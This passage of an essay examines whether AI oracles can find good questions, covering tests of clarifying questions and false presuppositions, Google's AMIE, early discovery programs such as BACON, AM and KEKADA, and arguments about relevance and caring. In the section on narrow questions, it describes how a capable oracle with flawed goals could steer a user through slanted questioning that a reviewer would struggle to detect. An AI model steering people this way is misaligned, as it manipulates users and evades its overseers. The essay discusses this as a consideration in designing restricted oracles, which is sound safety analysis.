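Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested whether reasoning models ask for information they need. They made 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a fact or the goal from complete mathematics problems. In one original problem, a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute and the goal is to find its speed in inches per second. Removing the fact makes the answer impossible to work out, while removing the goal leaves only a statement of the bicycle's speed.

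Five models received each problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction saying they could ask a clarifying question. The table averages their results over two sets of problems.

| What was missing | Asked, given only the problem | Asked, when told they could |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | 26% | 50% |
| The goal | 16% | 49% |

The models were least likely to ask unprompted when a problem had no goal, which is the closest the test comes to an open-ended problem. They usually made up a goal and answered that. For two models, Huang and colleagues could also read the reasoning that came before the answer. In about a fifth of the cases where a fact was missing and the model didn't ask, the model had already noted in its reasoning that it should. One model wrote, "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer," but answered without asking.

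This seems to be partly a habit that training can change. The researchers retrained a small model on examples that included clarifying questions. On the easier set of problems, it asked for 78% of the missing facts and 95% of the missing goals, and asked needlessly on only 4% of complete problems. But it solved only 73% of the complete problems, while the reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team built from the same base model solved 98%. Alibaba trained its model far more extensively, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to ask made the retrained model worse at mathematics.

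Knowing that something is missing is also easier than knowing what to ask for. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact, along with a list of possible questions to choose from. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The model should ask how many she had at the start, not how many she ate, which is already given.

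The best models chose the right question in more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but in only about 50% of the logic puzzles and 47% of the planning problems. The logic and planning problems were harder partly because they offered far more questions to choose from, about 38 and 46 on average, against three or four in mathematics. Li and colleagues then looked only at problems that a model could solve when given the missing fact. Accuracy hardly changed in logic, and reached at most 54% in planning. This fits the psychologists' finding that solving problems and finding them are partly separate abilities. However, the logic puzzles had true-or-false answers, so a model could have solved some of them by guessing.

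A conventional search program did much better than the language models, choosing the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. It could do so because the researchers had already fixed the goal and listed every fact that might matter, whereas the hospital manager has neither a fixed goal nor a complete list. When both are given, finding the question is a calculation, and current models' mistakes are weak evidence about what machines can do in principle.

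More recent tests have used agents working on longer tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 sessions of simulated office work with some information missing, and could ask the user for help. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, the first two waited until about halfway through to ask.

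Asking more often isn't necessarily better. In *LHAW* (2026), a related test of long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Gemini models more often asked for too little. An oracle's user would soon tire of answering unnecessary questions, and might start typing whatever made the questions stop.

### Correcting the question

When a question presupposes something false, the answer should correct it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether models do this, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, many of them false. They put each claim to the models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. For example, a user might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or demand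 an article with citations proving that it does.

Averaged over all five wordings, including the neutral one, the reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. With the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. So the models were least likely to correct the people who were most confident in their mistake, who probably need correcting most. A language model wrote most of the questions, and real users may state their assumptions less plainly.

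Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that make an oracle check every presupposition before it answers tend to "correct" sound questions as well. They tested how well various models judged presuppositions, using facts from an online encyclopaedic database for one set of questions. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, correctly rejected 94% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76% of the true ones.

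That can do a lot of harm, because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, and judged that about 13 had a false presupposition. Suppose an oracle receives 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, 130 of them false. At Gemini's rates, it would catch 122 of those but object to 206 of the 870 sound questions, so nearly two thirds of its corrections would be wrong. On questions about cancer, the same model accepted only 31% of true presuppositions. At that rate, it would wrongly object to about 600 of the 870.

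When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, simply answering the question did best overall. But they scored a needless correction and a missed one on matching scales. A patient who asks how long to wait before a herbal remedy shrinks her tumour could die if nobody corrects her, while a needless correction might waste a minute of another patient's time. How often an oracle should interrupt depends on how bad each mistake is, which is another judgement we can't make by measuring accuracy.

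Volunteered facts are harder to score than corrections. A test of corrections can list the false claims in advance, but almost any true statement could be a volunteered fact. If the traveller from the first section asks for the fastest train to the wedding, an oracle might mention that the hotels are full, that the return fare goes up on Sunday, or that the station has a good bakery. To choose sensibly, it has to guess why she is going and what she has already arranged. Volunteering more facts makes it more likely to mention that the hotels are full, but also makes her more likely to miss it.

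### Taking a patient's history

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Google's medical system AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, does the same. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports its best-known test. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

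The consultations took place by text chat, which may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot study that compared text, audio and video, using an automated system to score how well each side took the history:

| | Text | Audio | Video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Doctors | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

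AMIE led by about 21 points in text, but by less than one in audio and about nine in video. The estimates are rough, and the ranges for audio and video overlap heavily. Even so, a machine that takes a history about as well as a doctor is doing much of the questioner's work.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with 100 real patients in Boston before their urgent care appointments. AMIE kept running lists of possible diagnoses and missing information, and used both to choose its next question. Before offering an assessment, it summarised the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct it. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

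In the Oxford study, people often left out the symptom that mattered. A system that asks where the pain is doesn't rely on the patient to mention it unprompted. But Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show how much AMIE's questions helped. The doctors also received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment, which could have influenced the final diagnosis and made AMIE look more accurate.

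Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that doctors reviewed the chatbot conversation before seeing 44 of the 98 patients in the final analysis. They said it helped them prepare in 33 cases and might have changed their approach in 25. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* adds that supervising doctors found one invented statement and had to clarify clinical information in five cases.

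Every patient had already noticed a symptom and booked an appointment about it. The clinic's staff had ruled out emergencies, and the researchers accepted only patients with a single main complaint. People had therefore done the noticing and selecting, while AMIE did much of the framing and specifying. AMIE also had a clear aim, to reach a diagnosis, whereas the shopkeeper who asks an oracle what is wrong with her business can't give it one.

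### Narrow questions or a conversation

The 2012 rules favour narrow questions with checkable answers, and a strict version would rule out long, undirected conversations. But people often find their question in these conversations. The shopkeeper may start by complaining about the rent, mention that mornings are quiet, and only then realise that her regulars stopped coming when the bus stop moved. If she had to submit a finished question at the start, she would probably ask about the rent.

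The case for accepting this drawback is strongest if the oracle is much more capable than its users and might have flawed goals. A system that chooses which questions to ask also influences what people think about. It could steer the shopkeeper towards a decision without saying anything false, by asking about the rent and never about the bus stop. A reviewer can check one narrow answer, but would struggle to find a bias spread over 60 harmless-looking messages. The system would also learn more about what persuades her from each of her replies. Long conversations can also go wrong without any bad intent, as Laban and Hayashi found when models stuck to their early guesses.

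The argument against restricting an oracle to narrow questions is that they can also lead to harm. The hospital managers who forgot the counting rule could have asked a narrow question, received a correct answer and still lost 40. The restriction also affects novices more, because an expert can often write a good narrow question while a novice may need a conversation to find one. People who can't have that conversation with a carefully restricted oracle may have it with a less carefully restricted system.

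An oracle can ask a clarifying question without opening up an unlimited conversation. It could ask for one missing fact from a list that people have approved, as in Li and colleagues' test. The AMIE patients had longer conversations, but these had a fixed purpose, and a doctor watched each one, ready to stop it. The doctor would notice a distressed patient or dangerous advice more easily than a slight bias in which symptoms came up. A clinic that needs a doctor to watch every chat also saves little of the doctor's time.

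Another compromise is to explore the problem with colleagues or a weaker system, and take only the finished question to the powerful oracle. This might work very well for the hospital, since suggesting that the counting rule has changed takes broad knowledge but not superhuman intelligence. It would also be safer, because the powerful system would never choose the topic. But it can't supply questions that only the powerful system would have found, and those may be the ones people most need it for.

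## Programs that choose their own questions

A very capable oracle might be able to identify a question that none of its users would think to ask. Since the 1970s, researchers have been trying to build programs that find questions. The early programs could not act outside the computer, so they were about as confined as an oracle, but nobody gave them specific questions to answer. Their developers gave them some material and rules, then ran them to see what they produced.

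### Kepler's law in three steps

BACON, the program that caused the most argument, chose very little for itself. Developed by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, it searches tables of numbers for laws. In *Computerized Creativity*, a review of their 1987 book, Thagard lists Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb and Joule among the scientists whose laws the programs "discovered" (the inverted commas are his).

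In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, Downes describes how BACON searches. It applies rules of thumb, such as considering the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, or their product if one rises while the other falls. When some combination has the same value in every row, the program reports a law.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. With modern figures, and taking the Earth's distance and year as 1, the search goes like this:

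| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

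BACON's makers didn't give it the law or any rules about astronomy. But they did give it the planets' distances and periods, and left out everything else they could have listed, such as colour or number of moons. Choosing those two variables decided what the law would be about. Simon recognised this in his 1987 paper on scientists as problem solvers, where he compares finding a law in data to making rabbit stew, because the cook first has to catch the rabbit. In his own career, he had only once come across data that plainly had a formula in them.

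### The forger and the gold

In a 1985 address to the American Psychological Association, Simon claimed that BACON was creative. By Csikszentmihalyi's account, Simon argued that if two ideas are indistinguishable and one is creative, the other must be too. Csikszentmihalyi replied that a forger who copies a Rembrandt perfectly matches the painter's technical skill but not his creativity, because Rembrandt introduced something new to painting and the forger only repeated it.

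That is a good reason to be careful with the word "creative", but it is weaker evidence about what a program like BACON can do. The forger had the original, while BACON had only the numbers. If somebody could have run it on the same numbers in 1610, it would have found the law before Kepler did.

Csikszentmihalyi's objection about the numbers themselves is harder to answer. In *Motivation and Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1988), published in *New Ideas in Psychology*, he argued that such programs start from conditions unlike those in which creative work really begins. Liu (1996), a paper on creativity in design, summarises his case in three points. The critical part of discovery is finding the problem. Somebody who discovers a problem starts without knowing the problem, the method or the solution, whereas BACON's makers knew all three. The hardest part may be recognising a solution and proving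 it to other people. Csikszentmihalyi also thought the programs left out motivation, which raises the separate question of whether finding a problem requires having something at stake.

Simon had conceded some of this in 1962, when he and two colleagues wrote that the programmers of Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems, had supplied its significant problems. They added that the program did choose some problems itself. To prove one theorem, it would come up with others that might help and try to prove those first. Liu replies that these are only subproblems of the one the program already had. BACON did not come up with its own questions by observing the world.

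Simon answered Csikszentmihalyi in the same journal in 1988. He argued, as he had in the 1987 paper, that people find problems by the same kind of search they use to solve them. Suppose someone gathering wildflowers on a mountain sees something yellow shining in the rocks. She finds gold without having looked for it, because another task took her there and shiny yellow things attract attention. Scientists find new problems in the same way, when a result surprises them while they are working on an old one. Simon admits that this doesn't explain where the old problem came from, and he sets that question aside.

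Simon's own career fits this account quite well. He studied the Milwaukee playgrounds because they mattered to his professor's research, and a surprise there led him to his lifelong question. His work on word frequencies, the one set of data with an obvious formula, began similarly. In most books, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Simon came across figures of this kind as a young man and returned to them now and then, "like a recurring itch", until in 1954 he found that the share of words occurring i times is 1/(i(i + 1)). This gave him the new problem of explaining what process could produce the formula.

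Simon's examples weaken the demand that a machine start from nothing. His professor supplied the topic, and Simon still deserves credit for the question he found in it. By the same standard, a program has found a problem if it starts from somebody else's task and arrives at a good question that nobody had in mind. BACON does not meet this standard, because its makers had the law in mind throughout. Csikszentmihalyi, whose final reply in the exchange was titled *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One*, was not persuaded that more search would help.

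### Interest and surprise

Two other programs came closer to passing. Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976. It began with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as looking for examples of a concept or generalising one that had too few examples. The rules scored each task by how interesting it was likely to be, and AM did the task with the highest score. It then used the results to add more tasks to the list.

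For example, one of Lenat's rules favoured extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of divisors, it could look for numbers with unusually few of them. The number 12 has six divisors, but 13 has only two, which makes it a prime. Without being asked about primes, AM went on to reach the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

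In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found that the published account of AM didn't match the program closely enough for anyone to tell what had produced the discoveries. Lenat described a uniform method of working down the list, but the program seemed to contain special procedures that he hadn't explained. He also seemed to have written some rules with a particular discovery in mind. If so, Lenat had done much of the finding himself before he ran the program.

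In their own reassessment, published that year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat had expressed its concepts. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change to a short definition often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. This makes AM's interestingness score look less impressive, because the program was very likely to find something meaningful anyway. Random changes to a hospital's records would mostly produce nonsense.

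KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni built with Simon in the 1980s, chooses its questions by looking for surprising results. It simulates how the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out in the early 1930s how the liver makes urea. Before each experiment, KEKADA forms an expectation of the result. If the actual result is well outside it, the program takes on explaining the difference as a new task and proposes experiments to find out how widely the effect holds and what causes it. In Krebs's laboratory, the surprise was that the amino acid ornithine greatly increased the amount of urea.

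This is close to how a ward manager notices a rise in readmissions, so KEKADA did something like noticing. But it couldn't run experiments, so its users had to give it the results. Its rules came from a historian's reconstruction of Krebs's work, which drew on his laboratory notebooks, his publications and interviews years later. Downes doubts that such records reveal how a scientist thought. For example, the physicist Robert Millikan wrote comments like "beautiful, publish this" beside his figures, which show what he valued but not how he reached his results. Downes adds that Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did all the experimental work for much of the time, while KEKADA models a single scientist.

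A separate objection is that the historian had studied a successful line of work. Rules for choosing which surprises to pursue will look good if they come from a scientist whose surprises were worth pursuing. Simon reports that he and Kulkarni later generalised KEKADA to other discoveries, which makes it less likely that the rules fit only Krebs, but those discoveries were also famous successes.

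| Program | Who supplied the data | What counted as interesting | Who read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Its makers chose the quantities and entered the values | Trends and constants, according to its makers' rules | Its makers, who recognised known laws |
| AM | Lenat supplied the first concepts, and AM generated examples | A score that came from Lenat's rules | Lenat, who recognised primes and famous conjectures |
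| KEKADA | Its makers supplied background knowledge, a starting problem and experimental results | A large gap between a result and an expectation | Kulkarni and Simon, who compared its path with Krebs's |

### Questions from old papers

All these programs reproduced discoveries that their makers already knew. A better test would give a program only what scientists knew at some date, collect its questions and compare them with later research. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, did this for research on the atmospheres of planets around other stars. The paper is the most direct evidence on whether current methods can find questions, but it is a preprint by a single independent researcher who also built one of the systems tested, so other groups need to repeat the work.

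The main comparison used 4,040 papers published through 2020 as the past and 5,754 papers from 2021 to 2026 as the future. Each method produced its questions from the past papers, and Mao then fixed the wording. For each question, software retrieved the eight future papers whose abstracts were closest to it in meaning. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, read those abstracts and judged whether the later research had answered the question, made progress on it, posed it independently or ignored it. It also judged separately whether the research had confirmed or refuted the question's premise.

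Direct prompting was the simplest method. GPT-4.1 read 60 of the past abstracts and suggested the most valuable open questions, a task much like the meta-question someone might put to an oracle. The method that did best started from the evidence. A simple program with no language model looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, as when one team reports finding a certain gas on a planet and another reports no sign of it. GPT-4.1 then only had to turn the disagreement into a question. A third method used a fixed template for the wording instead of GPT-4.1. Mao also included two methods that didn't search for conflicts. Both turned findings into questions about whether they would hold up, one using randomly chosen findings and the other using highly cited ones. Each method produced 125 questions.

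| Source of the questions | Later papers engaged with it | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random findings | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Highly cited findings | 87% | 26% | 3.2% |
| Direct prompting | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicting papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

Astronomers went on to study the topics of almost all the questions from direct prompting. But they answered 15% of these questions, compared with 11% of the questions about random findings, a difference that could easily be chance. The questions from direct prompting were broad, and only 5% named a particular planet or other object, compared with 95% of those that GPT-4.1 wrote from conflicting papers. Someone who asked an oracle for the most valuable questions in this field would have received a sensible list of topics, but few questions that a telescope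 could settle.

This scheme counts a refuted premise as a success, because the question drew attention to a published claim that later turned out to be wrong. The gap between 13% and 0% is very unlikely to be chance. The highly cited findings also led to some refutations, but that method had an unfair advantage, because Mao's citation counts included citations after 2020, and a famous result attracts many citations when it is refuted.

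### Who deserves credit for the conflicts

Mao concludes that the ability to anticipate later research comes mainly from the structure of the evidence, and that the language model contributes the wording. Mao relies partly on the template version, which has no language model and so can't have remembered the answers from training. Later research answered 25% of its questions, compared with 15% for direct prompting, though the difference is not statistically significant.

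Another of Mao's experiments points the other way. It repeated the comparison with about 50 questions per method at each of four cutoff dates, and counted how many questions the next few years of research had answered:

| Cutoff | Direct prompting | Conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | Conflicts, fixed template | Random findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 22% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| 2015 | 12% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
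| 2020 | 10% | 34% | 16% | 4% |
| 2024 | 16% | 32% | 4% | 6% |

The combination of conflicts and a language model came first at all four dates. But the template version did worse than direct prompting at three of them, and overall it was barely better than questions about random findings. So by this measure, neither the conflicts nor the language model was much use alone. As with the novice and the expert using a weak or a strong oracle, it makes little sense to ask which of them produced the result.

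GPT-4.1 can't have remembered the papers that decided the scores in the 2024 row, because its training data ended in June 2024 and those papers came out in 2025 and 2026. The combined method did about as well as before, and its questions refuted premises at the same rate. Still, the model might have read an early 2024 paper that already resolved a conflict and worded its question accordingly.

Mao chose the field, the papers and the kind of conflict to look for. Astronomers had made the observations and published both sides of each disagreement. But nobody pointed the program to a particular pair of conflicting papers. The method therefore did find questions, by the standard that gives Simon credit for what he found in Milwaukee.

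A smaller test in the same paper shows how much can depend on an edit. It used ten questions from a more elaborate system, which drew on 37 hand-annotated claims and 16 human-reviewed links between claims. One question concerned HD 209458 b, a planet on which a well-known 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water. Three later analyses refuted that result, finding about as much water as the Sun's composition would suggest. The system had picked the right topic, but its original question took the low figure for granted. Before Mao fixed the list, a person reworded the question to ask whether the figure was real or an artefact of the analysis. Mao writes that nobody could have scored the refutation without this change.

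### What the scores measure

The percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring. Two sets of human readers, one a non-expert and the other a professional annotation team, independently labelled 90 of the questions. Mao measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The readers gave the same label to a little over 40% of the questions, but they would have agreed on about 30% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.17. GPT-4.1 agreed with the professional team slightly better than the other human did, at 0.26. Two newer models from different companies agreed with each other at 0.60, which would have looked reassuring without the human comparison.

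The 39% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of questions that science answered, though the comparison between methods is more reliable. When two other models scored the questions, the conflict-based questions worded by a language model still had more answers than the directly prompted ones under both models. But these models rarely labelled any question as answered, so they add only a little support. GPT-4.1 could also overstate the amount of relevant research. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, it still labelled 20% of the questions as having attracted relevant research, compared with 74% when it had the right papers.

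Later attention wouldn't measure a question's worth even if the agreement were perfect. One of the ten questions in the small test concerned carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. Astronomers couldn't address it until the James Webb Space Telescope was in operation, and if the launch had slipped by five years, a good question would have counted as ignored. A question on a popular topic will also attract papers whether or not it is a good one. Mao accepts both points and calls attention a proxy for one dimension of a question's value.

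The share of questions answered is itself biased towards small questions. Astronomers can settle whether a planet has ammonia much more easily than how planets form. Simon's question about how people make decisions was still open decades later, so it would have scored lower on this measure than a question about ammonia. Direct prompting may have done badly partly because it produced some questions as broad as Simon's, although a broad question can also be vague.

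GPT-4.1 is an old model, and Mao tried only one way of prompting it in one field, so newer models might do better when someone simply asks them what to ask. For a cleaner test, Mao published 200 new questions from four methods in August 2026, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The scoring will use papers from 2027 to 2030, so it can't begin before 2031.

### Ideas that people tried out

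Another way to test an idea is to have somebody carry it out. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, first collected opinions. More than 100 researchers in language processing took part, some writing research proposals and others reviewing proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's proposals as more novel than the experts', and perhaps slightly less feasible. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had chosen the broad topics beforehand. The model produced thousands of candidate ideas per topic, most of them near-duplicates, and a ranking program picked the best.

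In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out either a machine's idea or a person's. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell much further for the machine's ideas than for the human ones, and on several measures the human ideas now scored higher. The models behind these studies are now old, so we can infer little from the results about how good a current system's ideas would be. The results still show how far a reader's first impression of an idea can mislead, and the same problem applies to a shopkeeper who picks the cleverest-sounding suggestion from an oracle's list.

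Most recent tests of research agents supply the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents still lacked some of the judgement needed after a question is chosen.

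The laboratories that build these systems use them heavily for research, and their statements about who chooses the questions are fairly consistent. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude works under human supervision there, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. A model can also lead a piece of work without having decided that it needed doing.

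OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026 contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Some of the most striking results concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, subjects that mathematicians have long considered important. These results are evidence of extraordinary problem solving. The manuscripts might also contain fruitful questions that nobody had posed, but mathematicians will need time to find out which of them, if any, matter.

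### How many of the five steps

Machines have done a limited form of noticing. KEKADA detected results that differed from its expectations, and Mao's program detected papers that contradicted each other. People had decided which records each program would see and what kind of mismatch it would look for. The programs still did more than an alarm that goes off when readmissions pass 12%, because nobody had to name the particular planet or pair of papers in advance. None of them detected something that was missing from the records altogether, such as a customer who no longer comes in.

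The evidence for framing is also reasonable. KEKADA proposed possible causes for a surprising result, and a current language model can list explanations that the managers have forgotten for a rise in readmissions. The evidence for specifying is the strongest. Mao's conflict-based methods started from the same pairs of papers, but the premises of questions written by GPT-4.1 failed about five times as often as those of questions generated from a template.

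Judging an answer depends on whether a test for it exists. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with one. For the astronomy questions, two sets of careful human readers often disagreed about whether research had answered a question, so there was no firm standard for a machine to meet.

The evidence is weakest for selecting questions. AM chose its next task thousands of times, but it used Lenat's scores and worked in an area of mathematics where interesting things were easy to find. The ten questions in Mao's small test were ranked, and the top one is still open, so there is almost no evidence of whether the ranking was good. Mao sees the natural next project as learning which kinds of conflict lead to fruitful questions. That might produce a system that could choose well among 125 questions about distant planets, judged by what astronomers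 later wrote about, but a person would still have had to choose that standard and to choose distant planets over other subjects, such as malaria.

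## Whether finding a problem requires having something at stake

A program that ranks questions about distant planets above questions about malaria has nothing to lose either way. It can't catch the disease, and it won't be disappointed if the planet turns out to be dull. Some philosophers and scientists think a machine in this position couldn't find a problem at all, however well it solved the ones people gave it. Spelled out, the argument is:

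1. A problem is always a problem for someone.
2. What makes a situation a problem for someone is that it bears on that person's concerns, meaning what they need, want or care about.
3. Only something with concerns of its own can find a problem.
4. An oracle has no concerns.
5. So an oracle can't find problems. It can only work on those whose relevance a questioner has already fixed.

A tree that falls across a forest path is a problem for a man with a pram, but not for the beetles that move into the trunk. Examples like this make the first two premises easy to accept. The conclusion also depends on the third premise, which is easy to leave out. A forester who never uses the path might still notice that people with prams can't get through.

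### Machines that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland argued that computers fail to understand language because nothing matters to them. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he illustrated the problem of relevance with a sentence Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen. Boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so the pen is probably a playpen. A program might store the sizes of boxes and pens among thousands of other facts, but it would still have to work out that size was the relevant one. And if the previous sentence is about missing microfilm, the box could be small enough to fit inside a fountain pen.

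Haugeland blamed AI's long failure with such sentences on the approach of the time, which relied on explicit symbols and rules. He said he didn't know whether anyone could prove the problem unsolvable.

Haugeland took his claim about caring further in his essay "Understanding Natural Language". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on the essay, recounts his story of a woman whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" lowered her jeans in public to get it out. German has different words for sheepishness, depending on whether the person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only a translator who appreciated the woman's embarrassment could choose the right word, and that only a being with a sense of itself could appreciate her embarrassment.

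Haugeland also offered a clear test of understanding, which is whether a machine can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. Today's language models usually pass this test on anecdotes like the one about the rat. They can explain why the woman was embarrassed, though nobody tried to give them any dignity that they could lose. Haugeland's claim therefore looks wrong as a prediction about what a machine that doesn't care about anything could do.

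In the interview, he says that someone who didn't "give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, because the effort to resolve them drives research forward. Sometimes a scientist must also face having to give up the whole theory. KEKADA pursued such conflicts too, but it couldn't have decided that its rule for spotting them was bad.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It treats care and responsibility as conditions for understanding rather than extras that someone could add later. On this view, even a perfect translation wouldn't show that a model had understood the story. Nothing language models achieve could then refute the claim, but this also makes the claim matter less in practice. If an oracle suggested the question about the counting rule, the hospital manager could use it whether or not the oracle had understood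 it in this sense.

### What a bacterium has at stake

Hubert Dreyfus, whose work influenced Haugeland, thought that nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter in a situation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he gives the example of betting on a horse race. The horse's age and past results usually matter, but a quarrel between the jockey and the owner might matter too, or goldenrod near the track if the horse is allergic to it. He thought people can still tell what matters because they are already involved in the situation, and their bodies and needs make some facts stand out.

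In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of that book, Dreyfus suggested that detached, logical thinking may depend on "lower" and more involved forms of intelligence. He noted that computers were good at logic and bad at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. That contrast has faded now that computers recognise faces and voices well. Dreyfus's doubts were about digital computers, and he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body if they used components enough like our own.

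Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, base the third premise on biology. They attribute relevance realisation, the ability to pick out what matters, to every living thing. A bacterium has to keep making and repairing its own parts to survive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. If it meets food and a poison in the same place, two of its own goals conflict. A program's purposes, however, come from people, and its programmers have fixed the kinds of thing it can deal with. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance.

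They also argue that no algorithm could capture the whole process, because there is no complete list of the features that might matter and the relevant ones share no single property. A program would therefore have to search for the right limits to its search, and that second search would need limits of its own, and so on without end.

This regress would arise for any agent that tried to work out what matters from nothing. A bacterium avoids it because it inherits responses that helped its ancestors survive. Training might stop the regress in a similar way, by leaving a language model inclined to attend to some features and ignore others. Jaeger and colleagues would probably reply that these inclinations came from outside the model, but that doesn't show that an algorithm can't have them.

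Their position is also hard to test. They say that an algorithm can identify only problems that its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly, but almost any question a program found could count as implicit in its rules. Having a stake also provides little by itself. The bacterium could lose its life at any moment, but it will never notice a change in how a hospital counts its patients.

### Motives and creative people

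Csikszentmihalyi reached a similar view from his work with artists. *The Creative Vision*, in a passage Sawyer quotes, describes problem finding as involving more than reason and drawing on "the person's total experiential state". The student who chose the grapes because of summers at his uncle's vineyard fits this description. But the researchers didn't score feelings or memories, so the passage is an interpretation of their results.

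In *Motivation and Creativity*, Csikszentmihalyi accuses people who model creative thinking on computers of mistaking rationality for the whole of human thought. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that machines need feelings to find problems. People may use memories and moods to find problems that a machine might find in another way.

Mark Runco, who tested teenagers on problems they made up themselves, argued in 2023 that AI can produce only "artificial creativity". He proposed adding authenticity and intention to the usual definition of creativity, which requires only that a product be original and effective. In his review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, Runco (2025) praises a philosophical article for clarifying what people in the AI debate assume. He himself assumes that a product's origins help to decide whether it is creative. But in the model of creative thinking that he and Ivonne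 Chand published in 1995, motivation, like knowledge, influences problem finding. That is a weaker claim than the third premise, that finding a problem requires a concern.

Brainard argues in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge, and that current AI models lack it. Even if this is correct, a shopkeeper who learned from an uncurious machine what to ask about her missing regulars would still have her question. Curiosity matters in practice because it keeps people looking when nobody has told them to. An oracle doesn't look for anything until somebody asks, but that is because its actions are restricted, and it would be equally true of a curious oracle.

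### Finding someone else's problem

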